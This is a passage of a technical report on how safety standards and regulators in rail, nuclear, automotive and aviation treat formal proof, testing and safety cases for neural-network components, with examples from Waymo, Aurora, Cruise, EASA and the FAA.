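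Line 14 largely avoids the problem of detecting people on the track by using tunnels and platform doors, but a driverless regional train on open track has to detect obstacles itself. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, set out to build a safety argument for such a train. According to the project's outline, *safe.trAIn – Engineering and Assurance of a Driverless Regional Train* (2023), the evidence about the trained functions concerns data quality, robustness, uncertainty and explainability, within a continuous safety process. This approach is much closer to AMLAS than to the proofs for Line 14.

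Proof can still cover part of the argument. A train at 100 km/h that reacts within a second and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 510 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that it stops in time if the detector reports every obstacle at that distance. But at 510 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall spans about 0.2 degrees of the view, or about ten pixels for a camera with 50 pixels per degree. Engineers need tests and statistics to assess whether the network recognises a person at that size in fog.

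### Nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators have so far given principles instead of tables. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, Canadian and US regulators advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A network that marks possible cracks in scans for an inspector has little autonomy, but a missed crack could be serious if the inspector looks only at the marked places. A network that controlled a reactor directly would rank high on both. The paper is advisory and does not require any form of proof for approval.

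The approach fits the nuclear industry's earlier practice at Sizewell B, where a simple second channel backs up the complex one. A developer could back up a trained component with a conventional channel in the same way.

The 2026 edition of IEC 61513, the standard for nuclear instrumentation and control, allows developers to follow life cycles other than the ones it illustrates if they still satisfy its requirements (IEC, 2026). A developer could therefore use a process built around data and training, but would have to show that it achieves the same ends.

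### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include certain safety components of regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties do not apply directly to railway products, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when they make new railway rules.

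The Act requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. It does not mention formal verification, semi-formal analysis or assurance cases. A provider can use a proof as evidence of robustness, but the proof does not replace the tests.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

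## Road vehicle standards and approval

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof for software verification at SIL 4, while ISO 26262 only recommends it, even at its strictest level, ASIL D.

### Semi-formal and formal verification in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 distinguishes semi-formal from formal notations by whether their semantics is fully defined. It counts any verification based on a semi-formal description as semi-formal verification, but formal verification requires a proof against a formal specification.

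Suppose engineers draw an emergency braking controller as a state diagram with the states "driving", "warning" and "braking". For semi-formal verification, they could generate test sequences from the diagram, run them on the code and compare the results with the diagram. For formal verification, they would write a requirement as a formula, for example that the controller must leave "driving" whenever an obstacle is within the stopping distance, and prove that the code satisfies it for every input sequence. Semi-formal verification here is still testing, so a certifier should not read "semi-formally verified" as a weaker kind of proof.

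The 2018 edition grades the methods as follows, with the same abbreviations as for IEC 61508:

| Activity | Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing safety requirements | Semi-formal notation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Writing safety requirements | Formal notation | R | R | R | R |
| Verifying the software architecture | Formal verification | – | – | R | R |
| Verifying software units | Semi-formal verification | R | R | HR | HR |
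| Verifying software units | Formal verification | – | – | R | R |
| Verifying software units | Static analysis by abstract interpretation | R | R | R | R |

ISO 26262 lists alternative methods for each activity. Developers choose a suitable combination, preferring the highly recommended methods, and justify their choice. A team can therefore complete ASIL D software without any formal verification. Abstract interpretation, which the standard lists separately from formal verification, can also prove properties of a program, such as that it never divides by zero. The interval bounds used on neural networks belong to the same family of methods.

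Trained components often have a lower Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) than the brakes they influence. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) describes vehicle computers that combine ASIL D braking and steering with ASIL B perception. At ASIL B, ISO 26262 makes no recommendation for or against formal verification. Such a split can result from decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to ASIL B, together meet an ASIL D requirement. Two camera networks trained on the same images would be unlikely to qualify as independent.

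ISO 26262 also requires a safety case and, for the higher levels, a functional safety assessment. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, but can belong to the same company.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained components

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 connects ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the development of AI components. It calls for an assurance argument that the AI system meets the safety requirements allocated to it. This argument becomes part of the vehicle's safety case.

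Those requirements should account for how many pictures in a row a detector can miss. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If its detector has a range of 40 metres, the car has 19 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.4 seconds. With a camera that delivers 20 pictures a second, the detector can miss a pedestrian in up to 27 successive pictures before the car can no longer stop in time. A requirement for 99% accuracy on single pictures would not capture this limit, because a pedestrian's dark coat could make the detector miss them in 28 pictures in a row.

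The specification treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle. Developers write requirements for the data, design the dataset, collect and label the pictures, check the result and maintain it as conditions change. They also analyse how errors in the data could cause harm. The desired properties include completeness, representativeness, accurate labels and independence between the training and test data. For the pedestrian detector, a requirement about successive misses means that the dataset must contain video sequences. All pictures from one sequence must also go in the same set, because splitting them between training and test sets would make the test too easy.

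A proof about the detector would serve as verification evidence in the assurance argument, with the same limits as any robustness proof. Engineers can more easily prove that the vehicle will still stop safely after the detector misses 27 pictures, because that proof involves only distances, speeds and times.

### UL 4600

UL 4600, the American body UL's standard for autonomous products, appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design process, test method, notation or acceptable level of risk. The developer has to define acceptable risk and defend the definition.

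The standard consists largely of prompts, which are topics for the safety case to address. They cover the ODD, perception, machine learning, interaction with people, maintenance, software tools and the whole life of the vehicle. UL grades the prompts, so a developer must address every mandatory one, can leave out a required one only if it does not apply to the product, and can leave out a highly recommended one by giving reasons. Many prompts come with examples of known mistakes.

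UL 4600's prompts make omissions easier to find, because a reviewer who sees no argument about emergency vehicles, for example, can point to the prompt that covers them. But the prompts do not specify how good an answer has to be, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators. Formal proof is optional throughout. A safety case could use a proof to support a claim about the planner's braking rule and rely entirely on statistical evidence for the camera network.

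### The UN regulation on automated driving

Meeting these standards does not give a company permission to put a car on the road. In most large markets outside the United States, a government authority examines a vehicle design before sale, a procedure called type approval. Many of the technical rules come from a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29).

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves. It did so in two votes, according to an AFP report carried by The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Parties to a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Japan and Britain, adopted a regulation under which an approval in one country is valid in the others. Thirteen parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, adopted the same requirements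 without mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the first text as UN Regulation No. 185 and gives its scope as cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That seems unlikely because the parties that voted in June were unanimous.

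Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the final drafts, lists what they have to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine;
- a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence;
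- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads;
- monitoring and reports of significant safety events after the vehicles go on sale.

The type-approval authority reviews the safety case. It can use a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated for such work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

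A manufacturer could offer a formal proof in support of a claim, although formal proof is not among the validation methods on the law firm's list. How useful the proof would be depends on the requirement. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes specific requirements from general ones, using an older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping. One specific requirement in that regulation is the minimum distance to the car in front, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds of travel, or 26.7 metres. Engineers can write this as a formula and prove that a planner satisfies it, given correct measurements. The formula would need an exception for a car that has just cut in, much as TaxiNet's formula allowed ten seconds to reach the centreline. For general requirements, which have no metric, the manufacturer needs a convincing argument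 with numerical evidence.

Regulation 157 is more explicit about semi-formal analysis. It lists FMEA, fault trees, STPA and similar methods as possible bases for the manufacturer's safety analysis.

Regulators have been drafting guidance on how to interpret the new rules. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts let manufacturers choose how to apply the human-driver standard. They could compare the system with a model of a good driver or define the behaviour expected of one. Another draft lists several ways to measure whether tests cover the ODD, including by environment, scenario type and traffic rules, none of them sufficient on its own. If the system collides with something during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, where the system contributed, show how it has dealt with the causes. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group has already listed the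 safety-case requirements for improvement.

### Approval in Europe, Britain and the United States

National and regional rules differ more in who examines the argument than in how they treat formal evidence.

| Rules | Who examines the safety argument before use | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Type-approval authority, often with a technical service | Optional support for a claim |
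| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National type-approval authority, often with a technical service | Optional support for the safety concept |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Secretary of State for Transport | Not mentioned in the Act |
| US federal rules | Nobody | No formal requirement |
| California's rules | Department of Motor Vehicles | No formal requirement |

Without waiting for the UN, the European Commission set out how to approve the driving system of a fully automated vehicle in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Its recitals mention criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether the manufacturer's simulation results are credible. The original text also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence would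 take about 30 million hours without a death, so an authority has to rely heavily on the safety concept and the simulations.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A separate statement of safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves most of the detail about evidence to regulations, which the government planned to have in operation in the second half of 2027. Under the Act's most distinctive provision, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle can commit a criminal offence by giving false safety information or withholding relevant facts, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or suffers serious injury.

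In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls, but it does not approve designs before sale. No federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) deals with how 81 existing standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs, such as those without driver controls.

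The American vote for the UN rules did not change this. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), countries that belong to the 1998 agreement should start the process of bringing all or part of the text into national law, and must explain themselves if they find they cannot. A safety case fits poorly into American law because whether an argument is convincing is a matter of judgement. Federal standards must be objective and measurable so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, points out in its comments to NHTSA. The group supported the UN vote but suggests putting requirements for documents and procedures into a separate kind of regulation.

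California fills part of the gap. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A second agency licenses passenger services. Applicants for deployment describe their testing and certify that they consider the vehicles safe. In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well.

### The safety cases of Waymo and Aurora

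Two American developers have published the outlines of their safety cases. Waymo operates driverless taxis, and Aurora operates self-driving lorries in Texas.

| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system poses no unreasonable risk | The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads |
| Main division | Hazards from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service | Vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient; the company is trustworthy |
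| Form | A method for setting criteria and judging evidence | A tree of claims |

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe the company's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). For each type of hazard, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and collects evidence on whether they are met. A separate review checks the soundness of the argument from the top down and the trustworthiness of the evidence from the bottom up. Aurora's 2021 framework is easier to criticise claim by claim. Its "fail-safe" claim, for instance, is that the vehicle stays acceptably safe when components fail, and lower-level claims break this down further.

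Neither company publishes how much weight it gives to each kind of evidence, but proof has no visible role in either outline. Waymo's public evidence consists mainly of simulations and crash statistics. In a 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona and simulated them with the company's system in place of a driver who had to respond to another's mistake. The system avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of a human driver who is never impaired or distracted avoided 62.5%. The comparison fits the UN's human-driver standard well, though Waymo built both the simulation and the model driver.

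A fleet can have good crash statistics and still have a specific hazard. In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children. Comparing injury rates could reveal this hazard only after a child had been hurt.

Aurora declared its safety case complete for one route, between Dallas and Houston, and began driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. Within weeks, the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the person was not needed for safety, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the public framework contains the claims without the evidence, which lets readers notice missing claims but not check whether the stated ones are true.

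### The Cruise recall

The case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless taxis in San Francisco, shows how a missing context can defeat a safety argument. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

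Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after such a collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive about 7 million miles to have an even chance of encountering one, so road testing was an unreliable way to find the problem.

A hazard analysis could have found the problem earlier. With STPA, engineers would have asked when pulling over is unsafe, and one answer is when a person is under the car. Formal verification would not have helped without that insight, because engineers could have proved that the taxi always pulls over after a side impact even though doing so can be dangerous. The new UN rules address this case by requiring the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directs it otherwise.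 The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that such an agent may not be nearby.

The incident also showed how much regulators depended on the company for information. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty because its first crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

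### Can independent assessment make up for secrecy?

A developer that writes its own safety case, chooses the evidence and keeps both confidential gives the public little reason to believe the conclusion. The developer has a commercial interest in concluding that the system is safe, and nobody outside the company can look for defeaters. Developers reply that publication would reveal trade secrets and that an independent assessor can examine the confidential material instead.

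The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that judgments of a company's processes depend on who makes them, and that third-party review does not remove this subjectivity. It also fears that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess automated driving across the full range of situations. These are arguments against strict regulation of its members, but the case of the Nimrod aircraft supports the first one. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case, and the official inquiry found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Technical services for cars have a further weakness, because the manufacturer usually pays them.

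Under the draft UN guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the assessor may use claims in the safety case to choose scenarios for confirmatory tests, including scenarios at the edge of the ODD or outside it. For example, if a manufacturer claims that its car handles cyclists at night, the assessor can test that claim, which puts the assessor in a stronger position than only reading the safety case.

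The number of confirmatory tests limits what they can reveal. If the car fails in 5% of the scenarios covered by a claim, 60 randomly chosen tests have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails in 0.1%, the same number of tests has only a 6% chance. Confirmatory testing is therefore good at catching exaggerated claims but poor at finding rare failures. The assessor has to examine the hazard analysis and the simulations for rare failures, and the authority needs honest reports from vehicles already on the road.

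## Aviation certification

In civil aviation, DO-333 sets the conditions under which a proof can replace a test. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in 2011 as the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at Level A and 26 at Level D, and developers normally meet the verification objectives with reviews, analyses and tests. Under DO-333, they can earn certification credit for formal analysis instead, meaning that the authority accepts the analysis as meeting an objective.

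Before DO-178C, *Formal methods and digital systems validation for airborne systems*, a report written to supplement an FAA handbook, had already suggested what to consider when a developer offers formal methods in support of certification. A tutorial from the PHM Society (2010) says the drafters of DO-178C hoped to add new objectives, activities and documents, including some for abstractions and assumptions, and protection against common errors such as false hypotheses. A false hypothesis can make a proof worthless. For example, if engineers assume that the aircraft taxis at no more than 5 metres per second and also, through a typing error, at no less than 6, no situation satisfies both assumptions, so a proof tool can derive any conclusion from them.

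### When a proof can replace a test

A developer who wants credit for replacing tests has to show that:

- the notation has a mathematically defined syntax and semantics;
- the method of analysis is sound;
- every assumption is stated and justified, for example the range of a sensor;
- the proofs cover each requirement completely, and the set of requirements is itself complete;
- the program contains no unintended flows of data and no code without a purpose;
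- properties proved of the source code still hold for the compiled program.

Some tests on the aircraft's computer remain necessary, because a proof about a program cannot reveal a faulty processor. A developer who relies on a proof tool's output without checking it must also qualify the tool, which means showing the authority that it is fit for purpose.

The requirements must be complete because a proof covers only what they state. In the earlier example, the program should brake only when the aircraft is moving and a monitor has raised an alarm. Engineers might prove that it brakes whenever both conditions hold, but a program that always brakes also has this property. The three MC/DC tests would expose the mistake because the program should not brake in two of them. A proof can replace those tests only if the requirement also states when the program must not brake.

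### Which conditions a neural network can meet

How many of these conditions a network can meet depends mostly on its inputs.

| Condition | Small network with a few numerical inputs | Taxiing network with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Precise property | Engineers can write ranges of speed and distance | Engineers can write pixel changes, but not "every view of the centreline" |
| Sound analysis | Available, if it accounts for rounding | Available for small versions, hard for 100 layers |
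| Justified assumptions | Sensors stay within their ranges | Sample or generated images represent what the camera will see |
| Complete requirements | Possible where an older algorithm gives the right answers | No known way |
| No code without a purpose | Achievable for the program, but individual weights have no stated purpose | The same |
| Properties hold on the aircraft's computer | Needs separate evidence | Needs separate evidence |

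The condition about purposeless code is meant to exclude hidden functions. It seems to rule out every network, because nobody can say what a particular weight is for. For a small network, however, engineers can exclude hidden functions without explaining the weights. They can prove that the output is acceptable for every possible input, so that no hidden function could cause an unacceptable one.

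*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a slide presentation, describes a collision-avoidance neural network from Boeing that researchers analysed with the verifier Marabou. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The analysis uncovered unintended behaviour, as structural coverage is supposed to do for ordinary software, but only because somebody had thought to check for oncoming aircraft.

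### Overarching Properties

In the mid-2010s, the FAA began work with NASA and industry on an alternative to long lists of objectives. The result was three Overarching Properties, and a developer argues that a system has all of them:

- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
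- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

To argue for intent in the case of the taxiing aircraft, the developer would have to justify the 2-metre limit and explain what the aircraft should do where another runway crosses. To argue for correctness, the developer would need evidence from clear afternoons, since shadows at noon are a foreseeable condition. Innocuity is the most difficult to argue because nobody can identify the unneeded part of a network, whereas engineers can identify an unused function in an ordinary program and show that it does no harm. The developer could still argue that a monitor stops the aircraft before any unneeded behaviour causes harm.

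This approach does not require developers to do what is impossible for a neural network, such as tracing each weight to a requirement, and it accepts a proof as evidence wherever it supports the argument. It also requires the certification authority to judge without a checklist whether the argument is good enough. The properties were proposed as an alternative to DO-178C, not a replacement, so developers of conventional software can keep using its objectives.

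### EASA's learning assurance

EASA decided to write general guidance before approving applications. The guidance centres on learning assurance, which covers planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with design running down the left side and verification up the right. The new process has the shape of a W because it adds a second V for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps, which for the taxiing network would be:

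1. Engineers set the component's requirements, such as position errors of at most 0.5 metres.
2. They collect, label and process images for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the performance metrics, the candidate designs and the computers for training.
4. They train different versions and use the validation images to select the best.
5. They evaluate that version on the test images and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
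6. They convert the network so that it runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and use of memory.
8. They independently confirm that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the requirements for the whole system.

Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several versions of a network on the test images can invalidate guarantees about performance on new data. With 10,000 test images, the margin given by the generalisation bound rises from 1.2% for one network to 1.9% if the team tests 100 networks and picks the best.

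During the conversion in step 6, engineers may store the weights with fewer digits to make the network faster. A proof about the original weights then no longer applies to the network on the aircraft, but engineers can repeat the proof on the converted network or bound the difference between the two networks. DO-333 has a similar condition for compiled programs.

### Generalisation, stability and robustness

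Three properties of the trained network are meant to exclude unintended behaviour. Cofer defines them by where the input lies:

- Generalisation concerns inputs inside the ODD but between the training examples, such as a view from 1.3 metres off the line when the training images show only 1.2 and 1.4 metres.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around known examples, such as camera noise.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD, such as a picture taken just before 6 pm.

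Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's idea of robustness more broadly, also including small disturbances. A developer who claims a network is "robust" should therefore state which inputs the claim covers.

Formal analysis is best suited to stability, because a verifier can bound how far the output moves when the input changes slightly. It can help with robustness if the edge of the ODD is a set of numbers, such as a maximum speed, but not if it is a description such as "light rain". It is harder to apply to generalisation, for which EASA wants applicants to give quantifiable bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect these bounds to come from a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis. For a network with as many parameters as the full-size TaxiNet, the simplest theoretical bound is useless, so almost all the evidence for generalisation would have to come from independent test images.

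EASA does not require formal methods for any of these properties. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is exploring them as an acceptable means of compliance, alongside run-time monitors and automatically generated test data.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for applicants. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). These levels describe how work is divided between human and machine, and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. The paper's use cases include an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing. The system is Level 2 if a pilot supervises it and Level 3 (advanced automation) if nobody does.

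EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before operation, and none in components at assurance levels A or B. It also will not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. So although a monitor can make the aircraft safer, adding one does not by itself reduce the learning assurance required at the network's level.

### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

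In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint study of whether formal methods could meet EASA's objectives. The test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. An overestimate may leave a worn bearing in service, and an underestimate leads the airline to replace a good one.

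*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) describes how the Collins team verified a neural network estimator. This network is easier to specify than TaxiNet because its inputs are condition indicators, which are numbers that engineers calculate from sensor readings over a period of time.

They first wrote the requirements as mathematical properties. If f is the network and x₀ a known input, stability can take the form

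if every value in x is within δ of its value in x₀, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε.

With suitable values, this might require that a 1% change in the sensor readings never moves the estimate by more than ten hours. Another property was monotonicity, which the team considered over the whole sequence of an indicator's values in the time window. For example, if stronger vibration indicates wear, the estimate should move in the right direction when the sequence of vibration values rises.

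Proving directly that such a property holds for every possible input was too hard, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with many local ones, one around each point in the test data. They wrote these as linear constraints for an existing verifier. They then used abstract interpretation, which can prove a property but often ends without an answer, and searched for counterexamples in simulation. Together, the two techniques settle more cases than either would alone.

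The local properties leave large gaps in coverage of the input space. Suppose an estimator has 20 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and engineers prove stability for changes of up to 0.05 around 10,000 test points. Each proof covers a box that fills 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ of the input space, so together they cover at most 10⁻¹⁶. This overstates the gap, because real bearings produce only a tiny part of the possible readings. A fairer measure is the share of new readings that fall inside one of the boxes. Kirov and colleagues left empirical evidence for the reduction and a mathematical bound on its error to future work.

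EASA concluded that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. The study also used formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, to assess data quality. It does not recommend a particular tool. EASA named scalability as the main challenge and called for more research on models with many inputs.

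Verifiers have improved since then. In the 2026 competition, the best tool proved or disproved every property tested on Collins's three remaining-life networks. Its 17 counterexamples may be more useful to an engineer than its proofs, since each identifies readings for which a network violates a desired property. But these networks are far smaller than the full-size TaxiNet and work on a few well-defined signals, so the result is only weak evidence about verifying a camera network.

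The study was also not independent. Cofer works at Collins and says one goal was to establish formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance and Collins as a technology leader in the area. EASA's participation makes the result more credible, and the competition lets outsiders check the verification of similar networks, but neither shows that an authority would accept the same evidence for equipment whose failure can endanger a flight. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), such an estimator could also inform pilots about component health during flight. The proofs would be the same, but a wrong estimate could then influence a pilot's decision, so the safety assessment might require a higher assurance level.

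### What MLEAP added

EASA passed ForMuLA's findings to a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out from 2022 to 2024. EASA asked the consortium for practical methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative, how well a model generalises, and how robust the model and its learning algorithm are.

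The team reviewed existing methods, tried promising ones on small problems and then applied them to three aviation cases. One was a collision-avoidance system for drones, which takes numerical inputs, as did the networks that Reluplex verified. The others were transcribing air traffic control radio and inspecting aircraft from photographs, neither of which has a complete specification to verify against.

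EASA reports that the project identified and assessed suitable methods and tools, and proposed a generic development pipeline that implements the W-shaped process. This gives developers a starting point, but the authority still has to decide how much evidence is enough for each application.

### EASA's 2025 proposal and what followed

As with railways, EU lawmakers must take the AI Act's duties into account when they make new aviation rules. EASA responded with rulemaking task RMT.0742 and published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The draft contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way of meeting a rule, and an applicant can propose another.

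NPA 2025-07 proposes a general framework, which EASA then has to connect to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations or groups of rules to amend, on subjects from airworthiness and pilot licences to drones and ground handling. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to these rules. EASA also wanted to leave room for controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

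On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper and opened a ten-week consultation. The new issue covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems. An aircraft that taxis without supervision now falls within the scope of the draft guidance.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention the second proposal or a final decision. Until final rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives of its concept paper to individual projects through a document called a certification review item. The September paper suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how they verified that a model generalises and is robust. An applicant could answer with a proof, tests or both.

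### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA chose to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant record the problem and its agreed solution in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance keeps this process. It recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with networks that no longer learn in operation.

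The best-known case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise level to pilots. The best altitude depends on conditions such as aircraft weight and wind, and finding it with a conventional algorithm takes a lot of computation. Collins replaced the algorithm with a compact neural network. Since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at Level D.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and intended use, its ODD, its training data and process, and test results on its accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of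 the software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Cofer of Collins, do not list formal analysis among the evidence. Level D did not require it. Cofer describes Level D software as a black box that developers test against its requirements, with very little attention to how it works inside and none to unintended functions. Collins may still have used formal methods in its own development. The approval therefore sets a precedent for certifying a neural network, but not for accepting a proof about one.

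It is also a favourable case because an older algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, so developers can test very densely. Four inputs with 100 values each give 100 million combinations, which a computer running 1,000 tests a second can complete in about 28 hours. Even the small taxiing network has 128 pixels as input. If each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pictures, too many to test this way.

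Formal analysis could also close the gaps between such tests. Suppose engineers compare the network with the algorithm at every 100 kilograms of aircraft weight, and the recommended altitudes never differ by more than 100 feet. A verifier then proves that the network's recommendation changes by at most 0.5 feet per kilogram, and the algorithm has the same limit. No weight is more than 50 kilograms from a tested one, so the difference can never exceed

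100 + 50 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 150 feet.

When there are several inputs, their allowances add up. Cofer lists dense testing and analysis of how fast a network's output can change among the tools for trustworthy machine learning, and he considers them suitable for some simple systems.

### Six characteristics of a finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model reliably meets its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to show that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

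| Characteristic | What the applicant examines | Taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data | Position errors on labelled pictures |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates by day and by night |
| Expected error | The statistical error in prediction | Typical errors on new pictures |
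| Level of confidence | How good a calculated output is, in statistical terms | A 99% chance of being within 0.8 metres |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes with the input | Effect of camera noise on the estimate |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Pictures for every sun height and type of cloud |

A verifier can contribute most to sensitivity, and for small numerical networks also to behaviour. The other characteristics depend on data. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour may cause confusion because it treats some errors inside the ODD as part of the network's intended behaviour. TaxiNet's misreading of the aircraft's own shadow is one such case, and an applicant would have to catch it as an excessive error. Cofer also counts failures between training examples as unintended behaviour.

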